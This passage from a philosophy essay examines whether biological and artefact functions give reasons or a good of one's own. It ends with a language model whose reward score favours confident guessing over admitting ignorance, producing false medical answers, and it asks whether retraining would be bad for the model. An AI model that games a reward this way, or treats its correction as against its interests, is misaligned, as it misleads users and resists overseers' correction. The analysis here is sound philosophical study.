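Foot's later work suggests a way round the problem. In *Natural Goodness* she held that a person who reasons badly about what to do has a natural defect, much as an oak with shallow roots has one. What counts as a reason then depends on what good human reasoning would recognise. Someone might try to combine this idea with selected effects:

1. The human capacity to decide what to do has a selected function.
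2. To reason well is to use the capacity as it would work if it performed that function.
3. A person has a reason to do whatever good reasoning would favour.
4. So the selected function of this capacity determines what people have reason to do.

This is more ambitious than saying that the heart gives people reasons, because the function now belongs to the capacity that weighs reasons. But the second step has unwelcome results. If selection favoured the capacity because it helped people leave more descendants, a man who could father hundreds of children through a sperm bank, without giving anything up, would apparently be reasoning badly if he didn't donate. The capacity may have a narrower function, such as satisfying desires or keeping promises that maintain cooperation. Even then, a person could ask why he should care about doing what that capacity did for his ancestors. Foot did not have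 to answer this question, because she took her standard from the human form of life and not from selection.

### Moore's question about selection

Someone who knows that the t-haplotype was selected for disabling sperm can still ask whether it is good that it does so, and anyone who understands the question can see that the selection history does not answer it. Moore relied on open questions of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903) to argue that goodness is not a natural property.

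Post replied that two notions can refer to one thing, and he used heat as an example. Pigden's *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989) draws the distinction this reply needs, between the claim that no natural *predicate* means the same as "good" and the claim that goodness is a non-natural *property*. Moore's question supports at most the first claim. Both are separate from the claim about logic named after Hume.

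So the open question cannot rule out that "good" names a fact about selection history. But physicists did not establish what temperature is merely by pointing out that such an identity is possible. Someone who makes a similar claim about goodness has to show, to begin with, that goodness and the relevant selection history always coincide. There seem to be counterexamples. The first bear with extra sweat glands benefits from them before selection has favoured them, and the t-haplotype has a selected effect that is good for nobody. These cases are a stronger objection than Moore's question, because they seem to show that the two differ, while his question only leaves that possibility open.

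A defender could restrict the claim to goodness of a kind. A t-haplotype that disables more sperm would then be a better t-haplotype, and the counterexample would disappear. But the defender would still have to explain why "good" refers to this historical property rather than another that usually accompanies it. Richard Boyd proposed in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) that "good" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word, roughly as contact with water regulates the use of "water". People called hearts good for thousands of years before Darwin, and they seem to have judged by whether the heart kept its owner alive and active. If a cardiologist judged that the heart of Millikan's accidental double of a living person was good, and then learned of the double's origin, she would probably stop saying that the heart had evolved, but it is hard to imagine her taking back her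 judgment that it was good.

For functions to give us reasons, the defender would also have to show that the account of goodness preserves the connection between a thing's being good and someone's having a reason to want, protect or choose it. A person who learns what temperature is still knows why to wait before drinking hot coffee, because temperature explains why the coffee burns the tongue. The history of the t-haplotype supplies no such connection to reasons, and the history of the heart seems to supply one only because we already want to live.

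### Disease with and without values

Doctors distinguish organs that work from organs that do not, and often prescribe treatment as a result. If functional standards give anyone reasons, medicine is a likely place to find them.

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), Christopher Boorse tried to define disease without reference to value. He began with a reference class, such as women of a certain age. The normal function of a part is its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction within that class. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency. Boorse added a clause about limitations caused by the environment to cover conditions, such as tooth decay, that almost everyone has.

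Boorse, an early critic of Wright, identified a part's function with what it now contributes to an organism's goals, not with the effect it was selected for. His theory raises the same question about reasons. In a 1975 paper, he distinguished disease from illness. He argued that a disease is an illness only if it is serious enough to incapacitate the person, which makes it undesirable for her and gives her a claim to special treatment. He later gave up this account of illness, but he continued to hold that a diagnosis of disease does not by itself settle whether anyone should treat it.

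Critics doubt that Boorse kept values out of his account of disease. If a heart counts as diseased when it pumps less blood than 98% of the hearts in its class do, then 2% of hearts are diseased by definition, however well everyone is, and a treatment that doubled the output of every heart would cure nobody. Peter Schwartz argued in *Defining Dysfunction* (2007) that statistics alone cannot determine where to draw the line. Elselijn Kingma raised a similar problem about reference classes in *What Is It to Be Healthy?* (2007). Scarred livers are typical among heavy drinkers, so if heavy drinkers were a reference class, many of their scarred livers would count as healthy. Boorse needs classes based on age and sex but not on drinking, and Kingma argued that nothing in the statistics justifies this choice.

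Jerome Wakefield put value into the definition and kept it apart from function. According to *The Concept of Mental Disorder* (1992), a condition is a disorder if and only if:

- it results from the inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function, meaning an effect that is part of the evolutionary explanation of why the mechanism exists;
- it causes the person harm, as judged by the standards of her culture.

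Each clause prevents a different mistake. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright described "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made slaves run away. Slaveholders considered running away harmful, but the clause about function excludes drapetomania because no mechanism had failed in the people who ran away. The clause about harm excludes cases where something has failed but nobody is worse off.

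If selected functions were evaluative in themselves, Wakefield's requirement that a dysfunction be harmful to count as a disorder would be partly redundant, because a failed mechanism would already be bad in the relevant way. He added the requirement because he thought the evolutionary facts were purely descriptive.

### When a failed organ harms nobody

Some babies are born with one kidney that consists of cysts and does not filter any blood. The other kidney usually grows larger and does the work of both, and many people with this condition never have symptoms. The cystic kidney cannot perform its selected function. Boorse would call its state pathological. Wakefield would call it a dysfunction, but a disorder only if it harms the child.

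Surgeons once removed such kidneys routinely, but now they usually leave them in place and monitor the child. They changed their minds because of evidence about the risk of high blood pressure and cancer. Both sides of that debate agreed that the kidney did not work. If this gave anyone a reason to act, the reason was the same before and after the change in practice, and it seems to have had no weight in the decision.

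Boorse used cowpox as an example. The infection damages skin cells and stops them from working normally, but during a smallpox epidemic it could save a person's life. When Edward Jenner deliberately infected a boy with cowpox in 1796, he had a reason to *cause* a dysfunction, because it would make the boy safer. Wakefield can reply that cowpox is harmful in itself, even if it is beneficial on balance, and so still counts as a disorder. This saves his definition, but the reason to treat then depends on the balance of harm and benefit, not on whether the condition is a disorder.

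A body part's failure to perform its etiological function does not by itself give anyone a reason to repair it. Selection favoured the ducts that carry sperm because they carry it, and a vasectomy stops them from doing so. A man who wants no more children has no reason to have the vasectomy reversed. If he later changes his mind, he does have a reason, though neither the ducts nor their evolutionary history has changed.

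The failed kidney may still seem to be a disease, since textbooks list it as an abnormality. In *The Irrelevance of Harm for a Theory of Disease* (2020), Dane Muckler and James Stacey Taylor argued against Wakefield that a dysfunction can be a disorder without being harmful. Wakefield and Jordan Conrad replied the same year. The dispute matters to the definition of "disorder", but it doesn't settle whether a functional standard gives anyone a reason. If Muckler and Taylor are right, some disorders give nobody a reason to treat them.

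### When nothing has failed

Labour is painful even in women whose bodies are working as their ancestors' bodies did. An anaesthetist does not have to find a malfunction before giving an epidural. The pain gives her a reason to offer relief, and the patient's wishes determine whether she should go ahead.

Panic is a less obvious case. Randolph Nesse compared defences such as fear to smoke detectors, which people set to go off too easily because a false alarm does less harm than a fire. Suppose running away does an animal 1 unit of harm and staying when a predator is present does it 100. If the probability of a predator is *p*, staying does 100*p* units of harm on average, so running is less harmful whenever *p* is greater than 1%. An animal that runs when the chance is 2% will run from nothing 98 times in 100, even though its fear is working as selection favoured. A person with the same disposition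 in a safe city may have terrifying panic attacks on the underground. If her fear mechanism is sound, she has no disorder by Wakefield's definition, but she still has good reason to see a therapist.

Wakefield accepts that people may need help with conditions that are not disorders, so this is not an objection to him. His critics object instead that psychiatrists seem to recognise disorders without knowing whether a selected function has failed. Reading is too recent for natural selection to have produced a mechanism for it, yet many clinicians count dyslexia as a disorder. Wakefield answers that some mechanism selected for another purpose must have failed in the dyslexic child, whereas an adult who never went to school is merely illiterate. That may be true, but teachers help both of them without first finding out whether a selected mechanism has failed.

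Garson raised a related challenge in Luc Faucher and Denis Forest's collection of essays on Wakefield's work, *Defining Mental Disorder* (2021). An organism that detects early signs of a harsh environment may develop traits suited to one. If the environment turns out to be mild, those traits can be harmful even though no broken mechanism produced them. Wakefield has to say that such traits are not disorders, however much they resemble disorders in the clinic.

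Theories of function also disagree about old age. Paul Griffiths and John Matthewson argued in *Evolution, Dysfunction, and Disease* (2018) that the selected effects account handles it better than Boorse's statistical account, because biologists can ask how far selection maintained a function late in life. If selection hardly acted on hearts at ninety, perhaps a weak heart at that age is not malfunctioning. Boorse might reach the same verdict because weak hearts are typical at ninety. Whichever theory is right, a breathless man of ninety has the same reason to want a pacemaker, provided that it would help him and he could survive the operation.

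### What the function adds to a reason to treat

Consider again the woman whose heart is too weak for her to climb stairs. A doctor might argue for an operation as follows:

1. Her heart cannot do what selection favoured earlier hearts for doing.
2. As a result, too little blood reaches her muscles and she cannot climb stairs.
3. This is bad for her, and she wants to be able to climb them.
4. An operation would probably restore her strength at an acceptable risk.
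5. So there is a reason to operate.

The argument is just as good without the first premise, once we delete "as a result" from the second. If we keep the first premise but remove the third, nothing supports the conclusion. In response to the debate, Marc Ereshefsky proposed in *Defining "Health" and "Disease"* (2009) that doctors and patients describe the state of the body and say separately whether they value or disvalue it, without trying to decide whether it is a disease.

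The history can still be useful as evidence. Fever, for example, probably spread because it helped animals fight infections, which suggests that lowering a patient's temperature might slow recovery. Paul Young and colleagues tested this in 2015 by giving paracetamol or a placebo to 700 feverish intensive care patients with known or suspected infections. Over the four weeks after joining the trial, patients on paracetamol had a median of 23 days alive and out of intensive care, compared with 22 for those on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. What fever may be for gave doctors a reason to run the trial, but once they had the results, these were a better guide to treatment than the function was.

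A function may also matter because people have agreed that it should. An insurer may pay to treat disorders but not to improve healthy bodies, so a patient needs a diagnosis before the insurer has to pay. David Allen and Norman Fost devised two cases in 1990 to test whether such a rule has a deeper basis. Johnny and Billy are both eleven, and doctors predict that each will grow to 160 centimetres. Johnny's parents are of average height, but a brain tumour has left him without enough growth hormone. Billy's hormones are normal and his parents are very short. The same treatment might make either boy taller.

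Johnny has a dysfunction and Billy does not, though being short will presumably be just as hard for both. Many people feel that Johnny has the stronger claim to treatment. Norman Daniels defended a line of roughly this kind in *Just Health Care* (1985), arguing that a fair society owes its members the normal functioning that gives them a fair share of opportunities. He used Boorse's notion of function to say what is normal. But his argument relies on fairness and opportunity, and someone who cares about those may wonder why Billy, who will have no more opportunities than Johnny, should go without treatment. Daniels could answer that a health service has to stop somewhere and that citizens can agree on this line more easily than on most others. Johnny's doctor can appeal to that as a reason to follow the rule. But the reason comes from the value of a workable agreement among people who share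 the costs, so it would be equally good if they had drawn the line by height.

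## Whether having a function gives an artefact or an AI system a good of its own

A thing has a good of its own if events can be good or bad for it, and not merely for its makers or users. A child who lacks growth hormone can want to be taller, so we can easily say what is good for him without mentioning functions. A maple tree has no wants, yet acid rain seems bad for it and sunlight seems good for it, even if nobody cares about the tree. Some environmental philosophers think that trees have a good of their own because selection gave their parts functions. If they are right, thermostats and language models may have one too, since their parts also have functions.

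### From a function to a good

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Selection favoured earlier things of this type for doing F, so this thing has the function of doing F.
2. A thing that has the function of doing F has doing F as an end.
3. Whatever helps a thing achieve its ends is good for it, and whatever hinders it is bad for it.
4. So whatever helps this thing do F is good for it.

Gary Varner defended a version of this view for living things in *In Nature's Interests?* (1998). He argued that organisms have biological interests in addition to any desires, and that these interests lie in the performance of their organs' functions, which he took to be roughly the effects that were adaptive for the organism's ancestors. Some philosophers think that only a creature with desires can have interests. Varner answered them with the example of sailors on long voyages, who needed vitamin C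 before anyone had heard of it, so getting it was in their interest even though they could not have wanted it.

The sailors' case shows that something can be good for a person who has no desire for it, but not that functions explain why. Scurvy is painful and often fatal, and the sailors certainly wanted to avoid pain and death, so vitamin C was good for them as a means to things they did want. This explanation doesn't apply to a maple, because a maple has no wants.

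John Basl gave a more exact version in 2019, which Moosavi examines in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. On Basl's account, something is good for an organism without feelings if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends. An organism has an end if and only if there was selection for that end among individual organisms in the population it descends from. The restriction to individual organisms would exclude the t-haplotype, which spread without helping the mice that carried it. But if we extend the account to animals with feelings, the restriction does not exclude the elephant seals' fights. Whatever helps a seal to fight would then be good for it, even if fighting will probably kill it.

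The argument depends on what "end" means. If an end is only an effect that selection favoured, the second step is true by definition. But then Bedau's crystals have the end of gripping the stream bed, and the third step needs a reason to think that gripping is good for a crystal. If an end is instead something that benefits whatever has it, the third step is true by definition, but the second needs support, because a history of selection does not show that anything benefits. On either meaning, the argument needs more than the selection history to get from a descriptive standard to a good.

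Basl fills the gap by appealing to the intuition that achieving an end is good for the thing that has it. Moosavi replies that this seems true of whole organisms but not of much else. Eyes are for seeing, and an exercise routine is for making someone fitter, but the person benefits, not the eyes or the routine.

### Whether the argument stops at living things

A wheelbarrow has two handles about three feet apart because that makes it easier to push. People selected its parts for what they do, just as natural selection favoured the parts of a maple. Basl and Sandler's *The good of non-sentient entities* therefore applies the same argument to organisms and artefacts, and accepts that both have a good of their own. Other philosophers, such as Joel Feinberg, had considered this conclusion about artefacts so absurd that it refuted the one about organisms.

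Varner tried to exclude artefacts by counting only functions that come from natural selection. But it is not clear why the kind of selection should matter. Sune Holm pointed out in 2017 that natural selection can also act on lifeless things like crystals, which nobody thinks have interests.

In *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (2012), Holm used organisms that people design to challenge the selected-effects account of interests. Nguyen's example is an artificial cell called Eve. If interests require natural selection, taking away Eve's nutrients is not bad for her, although it would be bad for a natural cell that worked in the same way. Holm thought an organizational account, which bases interests on how the cell maintains itself now, might do better.

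Basl (2012), in *Nothing good will come from giving up on aetiological accounts of teleology*, defended the etiological account against Holm but gave up a "central dogma" of environmental ethics, that organisms have goods of their own and artefacts do not. If the choices of the scientists who built Eve count as selection, she has ends and therefore a good. By the same reasoning, a thermostat has a good too, because engineers choose its parts.

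Basl and Sandler find no other difference between the cell and the thermostat that they consider relevant. The claim that only living things have a good needs a reason, and the usual one, that living things are organised towards ends, also applies to thermostats. If a thing had to respond to changes and repair itself to have a good, computers would partly qualify, since they speed up their fans as they get hotter and isolate infected files.

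Basl and Sandler's position has an unwelcome consequence even for living things. A flower assembled by chance, like Millikan's accidental double of a person, would have no selected functions. On their account it would therefore have no ends, and pouring acid on it would harm nothing, although the same acid would harm an identical flower grown from seed. They accept this because they know of no other non-arbitrary explanation of how a plant can have a good. That is a reason to accept it only for someone who has rejected the alternatives from Foot and the organizational theorists, and who is surer that plants have a good than that the two flowers are alike in whether they have one.

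### Whose ends an artefact serves

Many people would say that the thermostat's ends are really ours. Paul Taylor expressed this view in *Respect for Nature* (1986) by calling a machine's goals derivative and a living thing's goals original. Basl and Sandler think this distinction could mean two things, and that neither prevents artefacts from having a good of their own.

The claim that an artefact's ends depend on people could mean that artefacts exist only because people have a use for them. But people bred blueberry bushes for their fruit, and alkaline soil still seems bad for the bushes themselves, not only for people who want the fruit. The claim could also mean that people's intentions are needed to explain why an artefact has its ends. Basl and Sandler answer with a couple who use genes and upbringing to give their child a strong desire to be a musician. The goal is still the child's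 own, even though the parents' intentions explain it.

The example of the musician shows that a person can have an end that someone else caused her to have. But the end is presumably hers because she wants it. A thermostat wants nothing, so we would need some other reason to say that keeping the room at 20 degrees is its end rather than the householder's.

Moosavi finds a third meaning of "derivative" that she thinks does exclude artefacts. A car transports people, makes a noise and pollutes the air, but only transporting people is its function, because people want transport. An identical car that came into existence in a world without people would not have that function. The car therefore depends on people for its function, as a coin does for its value, and not only for its existence, as a child depends on her parents. A lion's heart would be for pumping blood even if there were no people.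 A Merino sheep is a mixed case, because the function of its long wool depends on people wanting textiles, but the functions of its legs and heart do not depend on people.

She builds this into an argument of her own:

1. The parts of organisms have functions.
2. A function presupposes something with a good of its own that benefits when the part performs it.
3. Some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on the ends or interests of anything outside it.
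4. What benefits from these must therefore be the organism itself.

On this argument, organisms have a good and artefacts do not, because the beneficiaries of a car's functions are outside the car. This reverses the order of the earlier argument, since a function is now evidence that something with a good already exists, rather than the source of a good. Moosavi admits that the second premise is controversial. Anyone who accepts the selected-effects theory will reject it, since on that theory the t-haplotype has a function that benefits nothing. Someone who doubts that trees have a good could also reply that tree parts have functions only in Millikan's sense.

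Basl and Sandler suggest that even if people died out, it would be bad for our cast-iron pans to be left soaking in water. But we may mean only that a pan that rusts through can no longer fry anything. Maarten Franssen's *The Normativity of Artefacts* (2006) explains such judgements in terms of users' reasons. Very roughly, a good knife has features that give someone who wants to cut something a reason to use it, and a malfunctioning knife has features that give them a reason not to. On this account, "water is bad for the pan" would mean that water leaves the pan with features that give people a reason not to cook with it. If nobody is left to cook, nobody has such a reason, and the account does not require anything to be bad for the pan itself.

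Basl applied his view to computers in Basl (2014), *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*. He distinguishes psychological interests, which require a capacity for attitudes such as liking and disliking, from "teleo interests", which a thing has because its parts are organised towards ends. His thesis is only that if organisms without feelings have teleo interests, then so do machines without feelings. Someone who is sure that a chess computer has no interests can use the same conditional to infer that a maple has none either.

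Basl also mentions an objection from Connie Rosati and Jeff Behrends that applies to both. Perhaps "sunlight is good for the maple" only means that sunlight serves an end such as growth, in the same sense that petrol is good for a fire. The maple would then have goods relative to an end, but we couldn't infer from this whether its life is going well. The argument from function has the same gap, and calling the maple's ends its own does not close it.

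### How things without genes get functions

The first premise of the argument is that selection gave the thing a function. Millikan's theory covers even newly invented machines, which have no ancestors that did anything, through what she calls derived proper functions.

Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains these functions with some of Millikan's examples. Suppose selection favoured the pigment-moving mechanism in chameleons because it hides them by matching their skin to whatever they sit on. If a chameleon now sits on a cloth of a shade that none of its ancestors met, the mechanism has the function of producing that shade. This function is new, but it follows from the old one together with the colour of the cloth.

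The things that such mechanisms produce can have functions too. A honeybee that finds nectar performs a dance that tells other bees where to fly. Selection favoured the mechanism behind the dance for producing dances that correspond to the location of nectar, and thereby sending other bees there and bringing nectar in. If the nectar is to the south-east, today's dance has the function of sending bees south-east, even if no bee ever danced in quite this way before. In general, a product has an effect as its derived function if:

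- the mechanism that made the product has the functions of making it and of bringing about the further effect;
- the mechanism brings about the further effect by making the product;
- the mechanism made this product in roughly the way that such mechanisms did when they worked.

Millikan extends this to human purposes and to the artefacts people make to fulfil them. The first can opener was not copied from an earlier one, but its inventor made it to open cans, so that was its function. Later ones can have the same function both because their makers intended them to open cans and because they were copied from earlier ones that did so successfully.

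Derived functions also make it easier to see that something can have a function without having a good of its own. A bee's dance can fail to send other bees to the nectar, but this is bad for the hive, if for anything, and nobody thinks the dance is worse off.

Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017) explains new functions differently, by letting things such as neurons get functions by outlasting others, without being copied. Garson grants that derived functions could cover such cases, but he thinks it inelegant to exclude things that do not reproduce and then readmit them through a second kind of function. Roloff answers that Millikan needs no addition to her theory, because matching a background is an ordinary selected function, and the function of producing a particular shade follows from it as soon as the chameleon sits on something.

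Allowing persistence to create functions risks giving them to things that have none, as the stick pinned against the rock showed. Christopher Boorse gave a similar example in 1976, in which a break in a hose persists because the chlorine leaking from it knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. Basl and Sandler reply that the leak explains why the break persists but not why it exists, and that only an explanation of why a thing exists gives it an end. Garson cannot give this reply because he allows persistence to create functions, so he has to exclude the break through his population requirement, as he does the rocks on the beach.

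### A language model trained on a score

A language model computes its replies from a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text, and many then train it further with a reward score. The model writes several replies to the same question, a scoring program rates them, and the training procedure changes the parameters to make replies like the higher-rated ones more likely.

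Suppose that a developer wants a model to give people reliable answers about medicines. The model knows the answers to 80 of every 100 questions, and it answers these correctly. On the other 20 it can either admit that it does not know or guess in a confident tone, in which case it is right 5 times and wrong 15 times. The scoring program gives a correct answer to one of the 80 questions 8 points. On the other 20 it cannot tell a right guess from a wrong one, and it gives every confident guess 7 points and every admission 5. The average scores are:

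- for a model that always guesses, (80 × 8 + 20 × 7) / 100 = 7.8;
- for a model that always admits ignorance, (80 × 8 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 7.4.

Training therefore favours guessing, although 15 of every 100 answers will then be false. Suppose the model at first guesses on 1% of the questions it cannot answer, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a guess by 1.1, as some training rules do in simple cases. Guessing then rises from 1% to 99% in 97 rounds, following the same curve as the cells with water pumps.

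Two processes can share the same arithmetic without being the same kind of process. If the developer had made many slightly different copies of the model, kept the highest-scoring ones and copied those again, this would clearly be selection. The usual procedure adjusts a single model by calculating how to change each parameter and then changing it, so it is misleading to say that the parameters themselves survived a competition.

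The model's habits of replying fit the idea of selection better. The model produces both guesses and admissions of ignorance, the guesses score higher, and later guesses occur because earlier ones scored well. The two habits also compete, because the model can guess more often only by admitting ignorance less often. This seems to satisfy Garson's requirement of a population whose members affect one another's chances. Millikan's theory already covers behaviour that animals learn, so she could treat a new guess as, in a broad sense, a copy of earlier ones. A critic may object that this stretches the terms "copy" and "population". But Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued similarly in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training on human preferences can give a model's internal states functions that concern the world. They used these functions to explain how the model's words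 could have meaning, not to show that anything is good for the model.

If training is selection, a model's habit of guessing has a more specific function than scoring well, which is to produce confident answers where the model has no information. Training favoured the habit, like everything else it favoured, because it raised the score. But to conclude that the habit's function is to score well would be like saying that the function of a heart is to leave descendants and not to pump.

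The case for helping users as the system's function is weaker. The scoring program rated the replies before any user had read them, so no benefit to a user helped to cause the changes in the parameters. On the 80 questions, training favoured correctness, among other things, if wrong answers would have scored lower, and correct answers are usually helpful. Correctness made no difference on the other 20. If the developer had used ratings from real users, pleasing them would have helped to cause the changes, though a confident wrong answer may also please people.

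The developer's intention gives the model another function. She had the model built to give reliable answers, so on Millikan's theory giving reliable answers is a derived function of the model. It has this function even though the scoring program rewarded something else, just as a badly designed can opener is still for opening cans.

What counts as failure depends on which of these functions is meant. Suppose a user asks whether two drugs are safe together, and the model wrongly guesses that they are. The habit of guessing has done what training favoured it for, but the model has failed to do what its developer built it for. Suppose instead that a fault corrupts a few parameters, and the model starts to answer "I don't know" when it would otherwise have guessed. The habit has failed, but the model answers more as the developer intended. Like the conflicting functions of the t-haplotype and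 the sperm's tail, these verdicts do not contradict each other, because each verdict compares the model with a different part of its history.

### What follows for the model's good

If whatever serves a thing's ends is good for it, we should be able to work out from these functions what is good for the model. Suppose the developer discovers the problem and retrains the model to admit ignorance. The retraining is bad for the model if its end is to produce confident answers, but good for it if its end is to give reliable ones. Basl and Sandler could say that the model has both interests and that they conflict, as an animal's interests sometimes do. But with an animal we can usually also ask how it fares, for instance whether it is in pain or will recover. With the model, there seems to be nothing further to ask about once we know what training favoured and what the developer wanted.

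The case of the chance flower has a parallel here. Suppose a random number generator happens to produce a file with the same parameters as a trained model, so that both files give the same replies to the same questions. If history determines whether something has a good, damage is bad for the trained file but not for its duplicate. One could accept this result for flowers in order to keep the belief that plants have a good. Few people start with a similar belief about files of numbers, so there is much less reason to accept it for the model.

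Millikan would say that the model has functions and can fail to perform them. It departs from what the developer intended when it answers wrongly, and from what training favoured when it admits ignorance. Her standard is descriptive and does not determine whether either departure is good or bad for the model.

Burelli holds that an item that performs its function well is also a good item. To apply this to the model, he would have to decide which function explains why models of this type exist. The model is a bad medical adviser if that function is the one the developer intended, and a good producer of confident answers if it is the one that training favoured. Both judgements are about how good the model is of its kind. A model is not better off just because it is good of its kind, any more than an assassin is better off just because he is a good assassin. Burelli's position therefore gives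 the model a good of its own only if we add the third step of the argument from function.

Davies, Searle and Hardcastle trace norms to observers, which gives them even less reason to ascribe such a good. None of their views would make a wrong answer bad for the model. On Davies's view, someone who says that the model was supposed to admit its ignorance has only had an expectation disappointed. On Searle's, the model has its function because people value reliable answers, and the function would change if they valued something else. On Hardcastle's, the function depends on the inquiry, so an engineer studying the scoring program and a doctor studying the safety of the advice could assign the model different functions.

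The fourth position holds that functions involve a good, but that good must already exist for there to be a function. The medical model's functions depend on what the developer and the users want, so on Moosavi's account the developer and the users benefit. Bedau would ask whether the model has interests that do not depend on the value anyone else places on it. We cannot settle that from its training history, just as we could not show from the crystals' history that they had interests.

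The model might still have a good for some other reason. Basl thinks that a machine with the capacity for attitudes would have psychological interests, though in 2014 he saw no evidence that any machine had that capacity. If a model did mind what happened to it, some things would be bad for it regardless of what training had favoured, and even if the random number generator had produced it. A habit of saying that it minds would not help to show that it does. Training could have favoured that habit only because such replies scored well, and the habit's function would then be to produce those replies, whether or not they were true.
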